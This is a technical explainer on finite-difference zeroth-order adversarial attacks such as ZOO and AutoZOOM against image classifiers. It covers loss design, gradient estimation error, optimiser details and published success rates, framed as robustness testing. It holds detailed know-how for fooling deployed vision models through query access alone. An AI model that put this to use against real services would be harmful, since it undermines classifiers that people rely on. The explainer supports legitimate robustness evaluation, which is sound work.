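# Finite-Difference Zeroth-Order Attacks on Image Classifiers and the Reduction of Their Search Space

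## A classifier seen only through its scores

A finite-difference zeroth-order attack searches for a small change to an image that makes a classifier err, when the attacker can run the classifier but cannot look inside it. The attacker submits slightly different versions of the image and uses the differences between their scores to work out in which direction to change the pixel values. Testers use the same procedure to measure how much an image can change before a classifier fails.

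An image classifier is a function, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one number per class. The image enters as a list of $d$ coordinates, where a coordinate is the intensity of one pixel in one colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw number $Z(x)_k$ for each class $k$, which researchers call a *logit*. A last step, *softmax*, turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

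$$F(x)_k = \frac{e^{Z(x)_k}}{\sum_i e^{Z(x)_i}}$$

Most people read these scores as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The difference between the adversarial image and the original is the *perturbation*. Its size is the *distortion*, usually measured here by the Euclidean or L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all coordinates. With intensities scaled to the range 0 to 1, moving every coordinate of a 299×299 colour image by one step on the 0–255 scale gives an L2 distortion of about 2.0. An *untargeted* attack succeeds when the classifier predicts any wrong class, whereas a *targeted* attack must produce a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

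The difficulty of finding an adversarial example depends on the attacker's access to the model. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the weights, and the search is a fairly routine optimisation problem. The attacker writes down a loss that falls as the image gets closer to fooling the model. Back-propagation, which is also used to train networks, then computes the exact gradient of that loss (its slope along each of the $d$ coordinates) in a single backward pass. With *score-based* access, the attacker sees the class scores but no weights or gradients, like anyone who pays for a commercial image-recognition service. Such an attacker can only make *queries*, each of which evaluates the target model on one input.

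A tester who has the weights may still want to ignore them. Some defences leave a network about as easy to fool as before but flatten or scramble its gradients, so attacks that follow the gradient stall. The best-known example is *defensive distillation*, which trains a second network on the softened scores of a first one. In early tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then raised the rate to 100% with a gradient attack that used a better loss. White-box methods can therefore overcome a masked gradient, but only if the tester notices that something is wrong. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, a 2019 conference paper, describes gradient attacks as fast but brittle and score-based attacks as slow but fairly reliable. Score-based attacks can estimate slopes from differences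 in the scores, without using the broken gradient, but these estimates do not help if the scores themselves are flat or truncated.

Until 2017, most attackers with only query access worked around the missing gradient by training a *substitute model* on the target's answers to a collection of images. They attacked the substitute with white-box methods and hoped that the resulting image would fool the target too. The timeline in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) dates one exception, a gradient-free attack, to December 2016. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences a standard tool. It dropped the substitute and estimated the gradient of the target itself. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means minimising a function using only its values.

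ZOO succeeded far more often than an attack through a substitute model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, it forced the chosen wrong class in 96.8% of attempts, against 5.3% for Carlini and Wagner's attack run on a substitute. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figures were 98.9% and 26.7%. The substitute had the same architecture as the target, which should have helped it, but Chen and colleagues grew its training set from only 150 held-out images, so a substitute trained on more data might have narrowed the gap. A year later, *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) used the same loss but estimated its gradient with far fewer queries.

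Cost is the reason a successor was needed so soon. To get the slope of a loss $f$ along coordinate $i$, ZOO moves that one coordinate up and down by a small probe step $h$ and takes the *central difference*

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that changes only coordinate $i$. That takes two queries. Inception-v3, the network that both papers attack on the photograph collection ImageNet, accepts images of 299×299 pixels in three colours, so $d = 268{,}203$ and one full gradient costs 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds a query, which is within the range Chen and colleagues give for a single graphics processor, that comes to about three hours for one step of an optimisation that may need hundreds. ZOO avoids the full bill by updating a few coordinates at a time, AutoZOOM by probing along random directions, and on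 large images both search a space much smaller than the image.

The number of queries an attack needs matters to testers because, in a results table, an attack that ran out of queries looks the same as a model that resisted it. For this reason, Tu and colleagues warn that inefficient attacks "may give a false sense of model robustness."

### The loss

Both attacks minimise a loss adapted from Carlini and Wagner. Their starting point is a constrained problem: find the smallest perturbation for which the predicted class is the target class $t$. The condition "the predicted class is $t$" is either true or false and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. So they replace it with a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and add this to the distortion with a weight $c$:

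$$\min_{x \in [0,1]^d} \; \|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x, t)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $x$ the candidate. Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of $f$, and the one they settled on measures how far the target's logit trails the highest of the other logits. A score-based attacker cannot see logits. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote the same function in terms of the output scores:

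$$f(x,t) = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} \log F(x)_i - \log F(x)_t,\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

The inner difference is how far the highest-scoring other class is ahead of the target class. It is positive while the attack is failing and reaches zero when the two classes tie. The outer maximum makes this a *hinge*. With $\kappa = 0$, the usual setting in ZOO and the only one in AutoZOOM, the function stays at zero once the target class is ahead, and the only way to lower the loss further is to reduce the distortion. Without the hinge, the optimiser would keep adding distortion to make the model more certain of a wrong answer it already gives. With a positive $\kappa$, the function keeps falling until the target class is ahead by that margin, which is useful when the attacker hopes that the same image will also fool a different model. Chen and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 20 for their attacks on substitutes.

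For an untargeted attack the roles swap. With $t_0$ the original class,

$$f(x) = \max\Big\{\log F(x)_{t_0} - \max_{i \neq t_0} \log F(x)_i,\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

so the loss falls as the original class loses its lead over whichever rival is nearest.

Why take logarithms? Chen and colleagues call the step essential, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all of its score to one class, and the logarithm reduces that dominance without changing the ranking. The softmax formula gives a sharper reason. All the scores share one denominator, and it cancels when one log score is subtracted from another:

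$$\log F(x)_i - \log F(x)_t = Z(x)_i - Z(x)_t$$

An attacker who sees the full softmax scores can thus recover the logit difference exactly, up to rounding. The score-based attack can use the same logit difference as the white-box attack it copies, and lacks only the gradient.

Carlini and Wagner found that attacks succeed much more often with a hinge on the logits than with one on the raw probabilities. They tested both on 1,000 MNIST instances, with exact gradients and the same method of keeping pixels valid. With randomly chosen target classes, the hinge on logits succeeded in 100% of cases and the hinge on probabilities in 44%. Against the hardest target class for each image, the rates were 100% and 18%. They also found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped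 logistic curve that is nearly flat at the start. A constant $c$ large enough to get the search moving on the flat part is far too large once the curve steepens. Another probability-based loss in the comparison required a constant that averaged about a million.

One image from the ZOO paper makes the difference concrete. Inception-v3 labels a photograph of a bagel as "bagel" with a score of 97.0%. As the target class Chen and colleagues picked "grand piano", which had a score of 0.0006%. The log gap is

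$$\ln 0.970 - \ln 0.000006 \approx -0.03 + 12.02 \approx 12.0$$

and with the constant at 10, the value they used on ImageNet, the second term of the loss starts at about 120. The distortion starts at zero, so this is the whole loss. (By the end of the successful run it had gone the other way: the hinge stood at zero and what remained was a squared distortion of about 11.7.) An untargeted attack on the same image would start much closer. The runner-up class was "guillotine" at 1.15%, a log gap of only 4.4.

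On raw probabilities, the bagel's gap to "grand piano" would be 0.97, but the "grand piano" logit would have almost no weight in the slope of that gap. Differentiating the softmax formula gives the weight of each class's logit: about 0.029 for "bagel", 0.011 for "guillotine" and 0.000012 for "grand piano". An attacker who followed that slope would push the image away from "bagel" and towards "guillotine", and would learn almost nothing about how to make it more like a piano. In the log gap, "bagel" and "grand piano" have equal and opposite weights, and "guillotine" has none.

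The loss function is worth checking in any borrowed implementation of ZOO, because it may differ from the published one. For example, the version in Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.zeroth_order_optimization* computes its hinge loss directly on the predicted probabilities, whereas the published loss uses their logarithms. A failed attack with Holistic AI's loss is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack with the published one.

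### Setting the constant

The constant $c$ sets how much progress towards the wrong class counts relative to distortion. If it is too small, the optimiser can minimise the loss by leaving the image unchanged. If it is too large, the distortion term has little influence on the first steps, which follow the direction in which the hinge falls fastest, and the search may end with a larger perturbation than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner varied $c$ on MNIST from 0.01 to 100, attacks rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 they always succeeded, but with growing distortion. The best choice was often the smallest constant that still gave a success. Its distortion was within 5% of the lowest they could find in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

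No one knows that smallest value in advance, and it differs from image to image, so the thorough method is to search for it by bisection. The attacker runs the whole attack at one constant, then lowers the constant after a success or raises it after a failure before the next run. The listing in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library of attacks and defences, keeps the least distorted success from all rounds. For a white-box attacker, the repetition takes only extra computing time, and Carlini and Wagner could run 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations each.

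Each round of the search for a constant adds to the number of queries a score-based attacker needs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO ran up to nine rounds, starting from a constant of 0.01. Each iteration uses 256 queries to probe 128 coordinates, and a round on MNIST could last 3,000 iterations, so nine full rounds would take 6.9 million queries for one small grey image. Chen and colleagues stopped a round early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations, so real runs should have taken fewer, but the ceiling shows why they gave up the search on ImageNet and fixed the constant at 10. The example commands in IBM's *ZOO* code repository, archived since July 2024, also use nine search rounds for the small images and one round at 10.0 for ImageNet. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) likewise mentions fixing the constant as a way to speed up the white-box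 original. A fixed constant saves queries, but the resulting distortion depends partly on the setting and may not be the smallest that fools the model.

As a compromise, Tu and colleagues change the constant during a single run. Every 100 iterations on the small images, and every 1,000 on ImageNet, they multiply it by 10 if the attack has not yet succeeded and halve it if it has. At the first success, they also reset the constant to its starting value and clear the running averages of past gradients kept by Adam, the optimiser that turns gradient estimates into steps. They report that these resets lowered the distortion for every attack they tried.

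Switching removes the outer loop, but the starting value still matters. Tu and colleagues ran ZOO and AutoZOOM under the same switching rule from three starting values. The table gives mean query counts for targeted attacks on MNIST with a distortion limit of 0.004 per pixel. The version of AutoZOOM shown obtains its perturbation by image resizing.

| Starting constant | ZOO, first success | ZOO, within the limit | AutoZOOM, first success | AutoZOOM, within the limit |
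|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35,738 | 47,343 | 2,466 | 3,942 |
| 1 | 16,533 | 31,322 | 880 | 2,320 |
| 10 | 13,325 | 41,302 | 612 | 4,729 |

A large starting constant produces the first success soonest, and the documentation of the *Autozoom Attack* code also recommends one for this purpose, but warns that distortion rises. Many of the extra queries from a low start are probably spent waiting for the constant to rise. ZOO's mean of 35,738 queries is about 140 iterations, and the first tenfold increase comes only after 100. When the tester sets a distortion limit, however, the middle starting value needed the fewest queries for both attacks, because a run that starts at 10 tends to exceed the limit and then has to reduce the distortion.

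That ordering does not hold on CIFAR-10, where a starting constant of 10 took the fewest queries by both measures. This is probably because Tu and colleagues set the distortion limit there at 0.0015 per pixel. The average distortion at first success was already below that limit, so there was little left to reduce. A query count therefore means little unless the starting constant and the distortion limit are reported with it.

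### Keeping pixels in range

The minimisation must also stay within the box $[0,1]^d$, since intensities below 0 or above 1 are invalid. The obvious method is to clip every coordinate back into range after each update. Carlini and Wagner had a reservation about this because clipping changes the image outside the optimiser's update rule, so an optimiser with momentum continues from a point that its own update did not produce. Clipping inside the loss avoids this problem but creates flat spots. When a coordinate has drifted well past 1, the loss has zero slope along it, so the gradient cannot bring it back into range.

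Their preferred solution was a change of variable. The attacker optimises an unrestricted number $w_i$ for each coordinate and sets

$$x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh w_i\big)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every $w_i$ gives a valid intensity, and any ordinary optimiser can be used. With exact gradients, the choice of how to keep intensities valid has a limited effect. Using the logit hinge on MNIST with random targets, Carlini and Wagner got a mean L2 distortion of 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss, and all three succeeded every time.

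With estimated gradients it matters more. Chen and colleagues found that on MNIST the tanh substitution could make the estimated gradients vanish, and they put this down to limited numerical accuracy for pixels close to 0 or 1. The slope of the substitution shows how it happens:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dw_i} = 2x_i(1 - x_i)$$

The slope is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, about 0.002 for a pixel at 0.001, and zero for a pixel at exactly 0, where $w_i$ is infinite. Implementations such as the one in the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* therefore include a small constant to keep the arithmetic finite. MNIST images are mostly pure black background. ZOO's probe step is 0.0001, so probing $w_i$ for a pixel at 0.001 changes its intensity by about 0.0000002. The loss barely changes, and the attacker must measure that change by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers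 around 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so the difference can easily round to zero. A white-box attacker using the same substitution also gets a small slope, but back-propagation computes it without this subtraction, and Adam then scales it up.

For MNIST, Chen and colleagues went back to clipping after each update. They kept tanh on CIFAR-10 because it converged faster there and few pixels in colour photographs are close to the ends of the range. A tester can choose between the two before querying the classifier by checking how many of an image's coordinates lie near 0 or 1.

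For a coordinate at exactly 0, a central difference requires a probe with an intensity of $-h$. A model running on the tester's own machine will usually accept this value, but a service that takes image files cannot. If the software clips the value to 0 without warning, the two probes are only $h$ apart while the formula still divides by $2h$, so the estimated slope is half its true size.

Image files also store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the optimisation treats them as continuous. Carlini and Wagner rounded the finished image to the nearest valid intensities, which can undo an attack whose changes are very small. When rounding undid an attack, they searched nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time, and this always restored the attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the classifier.

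## Estimating the gradient one coordinate at a time

ZOO's central difference costs two queries per coordinate, and a cheaper formula exists. A *forward difference* moves the coordinate in one direction only and compares the result with the loss at the current image:

$$\frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

All coordinates can share the query at $x$, so 128 slopes cost 129 queries instead of 256. The argument for paying almost double comes from a Taylor expansion. Write $f'$, $f''$ and $f'''$ for the first three derivatives of the loss along coordinate $i$. Then

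$$f(x \pm h e_i) = f(x) \pm h f' + \frac{h^2}{2} f'' \pm \frac{h^3}{6} f''' + \dots$$

Putting the plus version into the forward difference gives $f' + \frac{h}{2} f''$ and smaller terms. In the central difference, the minus version is subtracted from the plus version, so $f(x)$ and the $f''$ term cancel:

$$\frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h} = f' + \frac{h^2}{6} f''' + \dots$$

The leftover is the *truncation error*. It shrinks in proportion to $h$ for the forward difference and $h^2$ for the central difference, so a step ten times smaller reduces it by a factor of 10 or 100, respectively.

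The expansion assumes a smooth loss, which many image classifiers do not have. They consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. As a function of any one pixel, each logit of such a network is a series of straight segments joined at kinks. Between kinks, the only curvature in ZOO's loss comes from the squared distortion, which has $f'' = 2$ and $f''' = 0$. The central difference is then exact, and the forward difference is off by $h$, or 0.0001 at ZOO's setting. If truncation error were the only concern, the forward difference would be accurate enough, and it needs fewer queries.

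### Rounding error

A smaller step also increases the effect of rounding error on the slope estimate, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds each loss value. Between 8 and 16 the gap between stored numbers is about 0.00000095, so a loss near 10 can be off by half that amount, $\epsilon \approx 0.00000048$, even if the computation is otherwise exact. In a central difference, two such errors can add up to $2\epsilon$, and dividing by $2h$ gives a slope error of up to $\epsilon / h$. A forward difference divides by $h$ instead, so its error can reach $2\epsilon / h$.

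Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove bounds for any function whose computed values stay within $\epsilon$ of a smooth one. For a single coordinate, their bound on the central difference comes to

$$\frac{M h^2}{6} + \frac{\epsilon}{h}$$

where $M$ limits the size of the third derivative. The table applies this bound and its forward counterpart to a loss near 10, with invented values of 10 for the second derivative and 100 for the third.

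| Probe step $h$ | Central: truncation | Central: rounding | Central: total | Forward: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.000005 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0017 | 0.00005 | 0.0017 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.006 |
| 0.0001 (ZOO) | 0.0000002 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 0.010 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000000002 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.095 |

At ZOO's step of $h = 0.0001$, rounding causes almost all of the error in the central difference, and a step ten times larger would make the estimate about ten times more accurate. The error bound is lowest at $h = \sqrt[3]{3\epsilon / M}$, about 0.0024 here. The second query still helps at ZOO's step, but mainly because it halves the rounding error.

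Rounding also affects the step itself because, as *Tools for Scientific Computing* (2021) points out, $x$ and $x + h$ usually have no exact binary representation. For a pixel between 0.5 and 1, this changes a step of 0.0001 by at most about 0.06%, which is negligible compared with the error in the loss.

Neural networks show the same trade-off. Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, compared finite differences with exact derivatives on small networks meant for solving physics equations. As the step grew, the error fell and then rose, with rounding error dominating at small steps and truncation error at large ones. The best step was proportional to the cube root of the number format's relative precision, multiplied by a factor that depends on the function. That cube root is about 0.005 for 32-bit numbers. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in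 deep learning, the best step was about 0.3, and they concluded that the format was unusable for this purpose.

How much does an error of this size matter to an attack? The bagel photograph allows a rough estimate. ZOO closed a log gap of 12.0 with an L2 distortion of 3.4, so the gap fell by about 3.5 per unit of distortion on average. With the constant at 10, the gradient of the loss must have had a length of about 35 or more somewhere along the way. Spread over 268,203 coordinates, that is a typical slope of about 0.07 each. The loss started near 120, where 32-bit numbers are further apart, and the rounding error at $h = 0.0001$ could reach 0.04. For many single pixels the estimate would be little better than a guess. (ZOO searched a smaller space on this image, in which each coordinate moves many pixels and the slopes are larger.)

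Chen and colleagues accept some inaccuracy, arguing that attacks rarely need precise gradients. They cite the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), a white-box attack that works using only the sign of each slope. Their own success rates on small images support this argument. But the estimate of a slope smaller than the rounding error can easily have the wrong sign or be exactly zero.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022) found such zeros when they applied ZOO to sensor and voice recordings in *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*. Across ten dataset-network pairs, attacks usually succeeded more often with step sizes between 2 and 10 than with 0.0001. Those step sizes do not transfer to pixels scaled between 0 and 1. Shen and colleagues attribute the zeros to the ReLUs, but the loss printed in their paper subtracts raw probabilities, whereas ZOO subtracts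 their logarithms. A loss based on raw probabilities flattens out whenever the model is confident, which may explain some of the zeros.

A tester who has the model's weights can choose $h$ by measurement. Mikulski and Uhl, for example, try 50 steps between 0.000001 and 0.1 and keep the one whose finite differences come closest to the exact derivatives. For an image classifier, back-propagation can compute the exact derivatives, even if the attack itself will use only scores. Without the weights, the tester can use a method like the one in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021), which balances the two errors by bisection on function values but requires extra queries. If the target rounds or blurs its scores, $\epsilon$ in the same formula is larger, so the tester needs a larger step.

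The default settings in borrowed code also need checking. Holistic AI's version of ZOO for tabular data sets $h$ to 0.2 by default, although a comment in the code still gives the published value of 0.0001. By default, it also probes one coordinate per iteration for at most 20 iterations, so one round changes at most 20 coordinates.

### Curvature from one more query

Adding the two Taylor expansions cancels the odd terms and leaves the second derivative:

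$$\frac{f(x + h e_i) - 2f(x) + f(x - h e_i)}{h^2} = f'' + \frac{h^2}{12} f'''' + \dots$$

Estimating the curvature reuses the two outer loss values already queried for the slope. It also requires the loss at the current image, which is the same for every coordinate, so 257 queries give the slope and curvature for 128 coordinates. An optimiser can use the curvature to set the step size, since the slope alone gives only the direction.

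The curvature estimate is much more sensitive to rounding than the slope estimate, because its rounding error grows as $1/h^2$. For a loss between 8 and 16, every stored value is a multiple of 0.00000095, and so is the numerator. After division by $h^2 = 0.00000001$, the estimated curvature can only be 0, ±95, ±191 and so on, which is too coarse to resolve a true curvature of 2. The spacing narrows as the loss falls, to about 1.5 when the loss is near 0.16, which is roughly the squared distortion of ZOO's average successful targeted attack on CIFAR-10.

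Mikulski and Uhl find that the best step for estimating second derivatives is proportional to the fourth root of the relative precision. In 32-bit arithmetic this root is about 0.019, which is then multiplied by a factor that depends on the function. ZOO uses a step of 0.0001 for both first and second derivatives. A larger step would also suit ReLU networks better because it averages over several kinks. With a tiny step, the second-derivative estimate is either the constant 2 from the distortion term or, when a kink falls between the probes, a large spike.

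### One iteration of ZOO

On small images, one iteration goes as follows.

1. The attack draws 128 coordinates at random. On large images it can favour coordinates that seem more important.
2. It builds 256 images, two for each drawn coordinate, with that coordinate moved up or down by $h$ and everything else unchanged.
3. It queries the model on all 256, which a graphics processor can evaluate as a batch, and computes the loss for each.
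4. It takes the 128 central differences.
5. It turns each slope into a change of that coordinate, using either Adam or Newton's method, and applies all 128 changes together.

The attack then draws coordinates again. A query at the updated image shows whether the attack has succeeded and can also supply the middle value shared by the next iteration's curvature estimates.

*Adam* is an optimiser that scales each coordinate's step by the slopes it has seen there before. For coordinate $i$ it keeps a running average $M_i$ of the slopes and a running average $v_i$ of their squares. With $\hat g_i$ the newly estimated slope,

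$$M_i \leftarrow 0.9\,M_i + 0.1\,\hat g_i, \qquad v_i \leftarrow 0.999\,v_i + 0.001\,\hat g_i^2$$

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by $1 - 0.9^{T_i}$ and $1 - 0.999^{T_i}$, where $T_i$ counts the updates so far, including the current one. With $\hat M_i$ and $\hat v_i$ for the corrected averages, the change is

$$\delta_i = -\eta\, \frac{\hat M_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + 10^{-8}}$$

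where $\eta$ is the step size, 0.01 on the small images. In ordinary training, Adam updates all coordinates together and needs only one counter. ZOO draws coordinates at random, so each has its own counter as well as its own averages.

At a coordinate's first update, $\hat M_i$ equals the estimated slope and $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ equals its absolute value, so the coordinate moves by almost exactly 0.01 whatever the slope's size. The slope's sign therefore matters more than its size. A coordinate whose estimated slope is only rounding error also moves as far as one that affects the loss, unless the estimate is exactly zero.

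The Newton version approximates the loss along the coordinate by a parabola with the estimated slope $\hat g_i$ and curvature $\hat h_i$. If the curvature is positive, the parabola has its lowest point at $-\hat g_i / \hat h_i$, and ZOO moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way there. If the curvature is negative, the same formula gives the parabola's highest point, so moving towards it would increase the loss. If the curvature is zero, the formula divides by zero. In both of these cases, ZOO takes a plain gradient step, $-\eta\,\hat g_i$, instead.

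### One update by hand

Suppose that the loss at the current image is exactly 10 and that one coordinate stands at 0.41. ZOO has drawn this coordinate once before, with an estimated slope of −2, and Adam moved it from 0.40 to 0.41. The stored averages are then $M = 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.2$ and $v = 0.001 \times 4 = 0.004$. (All the numbers are invented.)

The attack draws the coordinate again. The probe at 0.4101 gives a loss of 9.9998802 and the probe at 0.4099 gives 10.0001202. The slope is

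$$\frac{9.9998802 - 10.0001202}{0.0002} = -1.2$$

so making the pixel brighter lowers the loss. Adam's averages become

$$M = 0.9 \times (-0.2) + 0.1 \times (-1.2) = -0.30$$

$$v = 0.999 \times 0.004 + 0.001 \times 1.44 = 0.005436$$

At the second update, the corrections divide these by 0.19 and 0.001999, which gives −1.579 and 2.719. The change is $0.01 \times 1.579 / \sqrt{2.719} \approx 0.0096$, and the coordinate moves to about 0.4196.

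For the Newton version, the curvature is

$$\frac{9.9998802 - 20 + 10.0001202}{0.00000001} = 40$$

The parabola has its minimum 0.03 away, and with $\eta = 0.01$ ZOO moves by 0.0003, one hundredth of that distance.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the two losses round to about 9.9998798 and 10.0001202, which are equally far from 10. The estimated slope is now −1.2016, an error of about 0.1%, but the estimated curvature is zero. ZOO therefore falls back to the gradient step and moves the coordinate by 0.012, forty times as far as it would with the true curvature. The longer step happens to be better in this example, but a Newton step is generally hard to tune when its length depends on the last digit of the loss.

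### Updating before the gradient is complete

Estimating the full gradient on a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, two for each of its 3,072 coordinates, and allows one update of the whole image. ZOO can run 24 iterations with the same number of queries. Both approaches make the same total number of coordinate updates, but ZOO estimates the derivatives for each batch of coordinates on an image that already includes the earlier changes.

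Updating one coordinate before estimating the next helps when coordinates interact. Suppose that brightening either of two neighbouring pixels is enough to push the target class ahead. A full gradient has a steep slope for both pixels, so an attack that follows it changes both. If ZOO changes one pixel first, the other may no longer need changing, which reduces the distortion. The attack can also succeed before it has made enough queries to estimate one full gradient, though this would be almost the only benefit if the coordinates did not interact. Chen and colleagues compare the method to training a network on small batches of examples, where many rough updates usually work better than one precise update.

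The attack draws coordinates at random, so after 24 batches on CIFAR-10 it has on average missed about 36% of them and updated others two or more times.

### Resetting Adam at the first success

When the attack first succeeds, the hinge reaches zero, and the slopes, which had pushed the image towards the wrong class, now point back towards the original. Chen and colleagues noticed that their optimiser nevertheless kept raising the target class's score and was slow to reduce the distortion. They blamed Adam's running averages, which become outdated because there are so many coordinates and each average changes only when the attack draws its coordinate. On CIFAR-10, that happens about once in 24 iterations. In the largest space they searched on ImageNet, with 49,152 coordinates, uniform draws would reach each one about once in 384 iterations.

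For example, a coordinate's slope may have stayed near −5 while the coordinate rose to 0.02 above its original value. When the attack succeeds, the true slope becomes $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$, so the coordinate should move down. But $\hat M$ is still about −4.5 after the next draw and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is about 5, so Adam moves the coordinate up by another 0.009. Even if $\hat M$ adjusted at once, the old value of $\hat v$ would shrink the downward step to about 0.00008. Chen and colleagues therefore clear all averages and counters at the first success. The next update then moves the coordinate down by the full 0.01.

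Their evidence for the reset comes from a single image, the bagel photograph, where the final L2 distortion was 3.425 with the reset and 3.479 without it, a reduction of 1.6%. The later AutoZOOM tests, in which resets lowered the distortion for every attack, are better evidence. In the code that Chen and colleagues published, the reset is off unless the tester turns it on, and the example commands do so for ImageNet but not for MNIST.

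### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2017, Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on the small, undefended convolutional networks that Carlini and Wagner had used. For untargeted attacks, they drew 200 test images from each dataset. For targeted attacks, they drew 100 and tried to force each of the nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attacks per dataset. They skipped images that the network already misclassified. The images are small enough for ZOO to search every coordinate.

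The table compares ZOO with the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack and with two attacks on a substitute model, one using Carlini and Wagner's method and the other using FGSM, which takes a single step of fixed size. Each cell gives the success rate, mean L2 distortion and mean time per attack in minutes.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
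| White-box Carlini–Wagner | 100%; 1.48; 0.48 | 100%; 2.01; 0.53 | 100%; 0.180; 0.20 | 100%; 0.380; 0.16 |
| ZOO-Adam | 100%; 1.50; 1.38 | 98.9%; 1.99; 1.62 | 100%; 0.200; 3.43 | 96.8%; 0.399; 3.95 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100%; 1.52; 2.75 | 98.9%; 2.06; 2.06 | 100%; 0.236; 4.41 | 97.0%; 0.542; 4.40 |
| Substitute, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3%; 3.61; 0.76 | 26.7%; 5.27; 0.80 | 25.3%; 2.97; 0.47 | 5.3%; 5.74; 0.49 |
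| Substitute, FGSM | 40.6%; –; under 0.01 | 7.5%; –; under 0.01 | 76.1%; –; under 0.01 | 11.5%; –; under 0.01 |

The times for the substitute attacks leave out training, which took 6.2 minutes on MNIST and 7.8 on CIFAR-10.

ZOO with Adam almost matched the white-box attack. It failed in about 10 of the 900 targeted attacks on MNIST and about 29 on CIFAR-10. Its mean distortion was within 1% of the white-box attack's on MNIST and 5% to 11% higher on CIFAR-10. On targeted MNIST attacks, ZOO's mean distortion was slightly lower, probably because the mean covers only successful attacks and the failed ones are likely to be those that need the most distortion.

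The larger gap on CIFAR-10 is consistent with ZOO updating each coordinate fewer times there. In one full round, the white-box attack updated every coordinate 1,000 times. ZOO's 3,000 iterations on MNIST updated each of the 784 coordinates about 490 times, and its 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 updated each of the 3,072 coordinates only about 42 times. More iterations might have narrowed the gap.

FGSM's 76.1% success rate on CIFAR-10 is the best result for any substitute attack, but it comes from changing every coordinate by 0.4, where the full range is 1. Before clipping, that is an L2 distortion of about 22, roughly a hundred times ZOO's.

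Adam usually beat Newton. It was faster and produced less distortion in all four settings. The difference in distortion was largest on targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, where Newton's mean was 36% higher. Newton's only lead was a success rate of 97.0% against 96.8%, a difference of about two attacks in 900. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Newton, since Chen and colleagues report a step size of 0.01 for all methods. That is a common choice for Adam, but a textbook Newton step goes all the way to the parabola's minimum. In the notes to their released code, Chen and colleagues add that Adam works better with well-tuned settings, while Newton is more stable near the optimum. At that point the loss is lower, the curvature estimates are finer, and Newton has no running averages that could be out of date.

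Later work developed both ideas. In *Hessian-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2018) used curvature in a new attack and proved that the attack needs fewer queries when the curvature has a suitable structure. *ZO-AdaMM*, from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, takes a modified version of Adam that has convergence proofs and adapts it to optimisation using only function values.

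ZOO's running times understate the cost of an attack, since a commercial service may charge for every probe in a batch. Tu and colleagues, including four of ZOO's five authors, later attributed the excessive number of queries to the coordinate-wise estimator.

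## Choosing which coordinates to query

On small images, ZOO draws its coordinates uniformly at random. Whether another method works better depends on how unevenly the slopes are distributed. Adam moves each newly drawn coordinate by about the same distance, so a batch of updates lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the sum of the absolute slopes of its coordinates. If all slopes have the same size, no method beats a uniform draw. If 10% of the coordinates have slopes five times as large as the rest, a batch drawn only from those coordinates lowers the loss 3.6 times as much as a uniform batch, for the same number of queries. Drawing each coordinate with a probability proportional to its absolute slope lowers it 1.7 times as much.

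The attacker does not know the slopes in advance, and measuring them uses up the queries that a better choice of coordinates was meant to save. A useful method therefore needs either some indication, without extra queries, of which coordinates are steep or a way to measure many coordinates at once.

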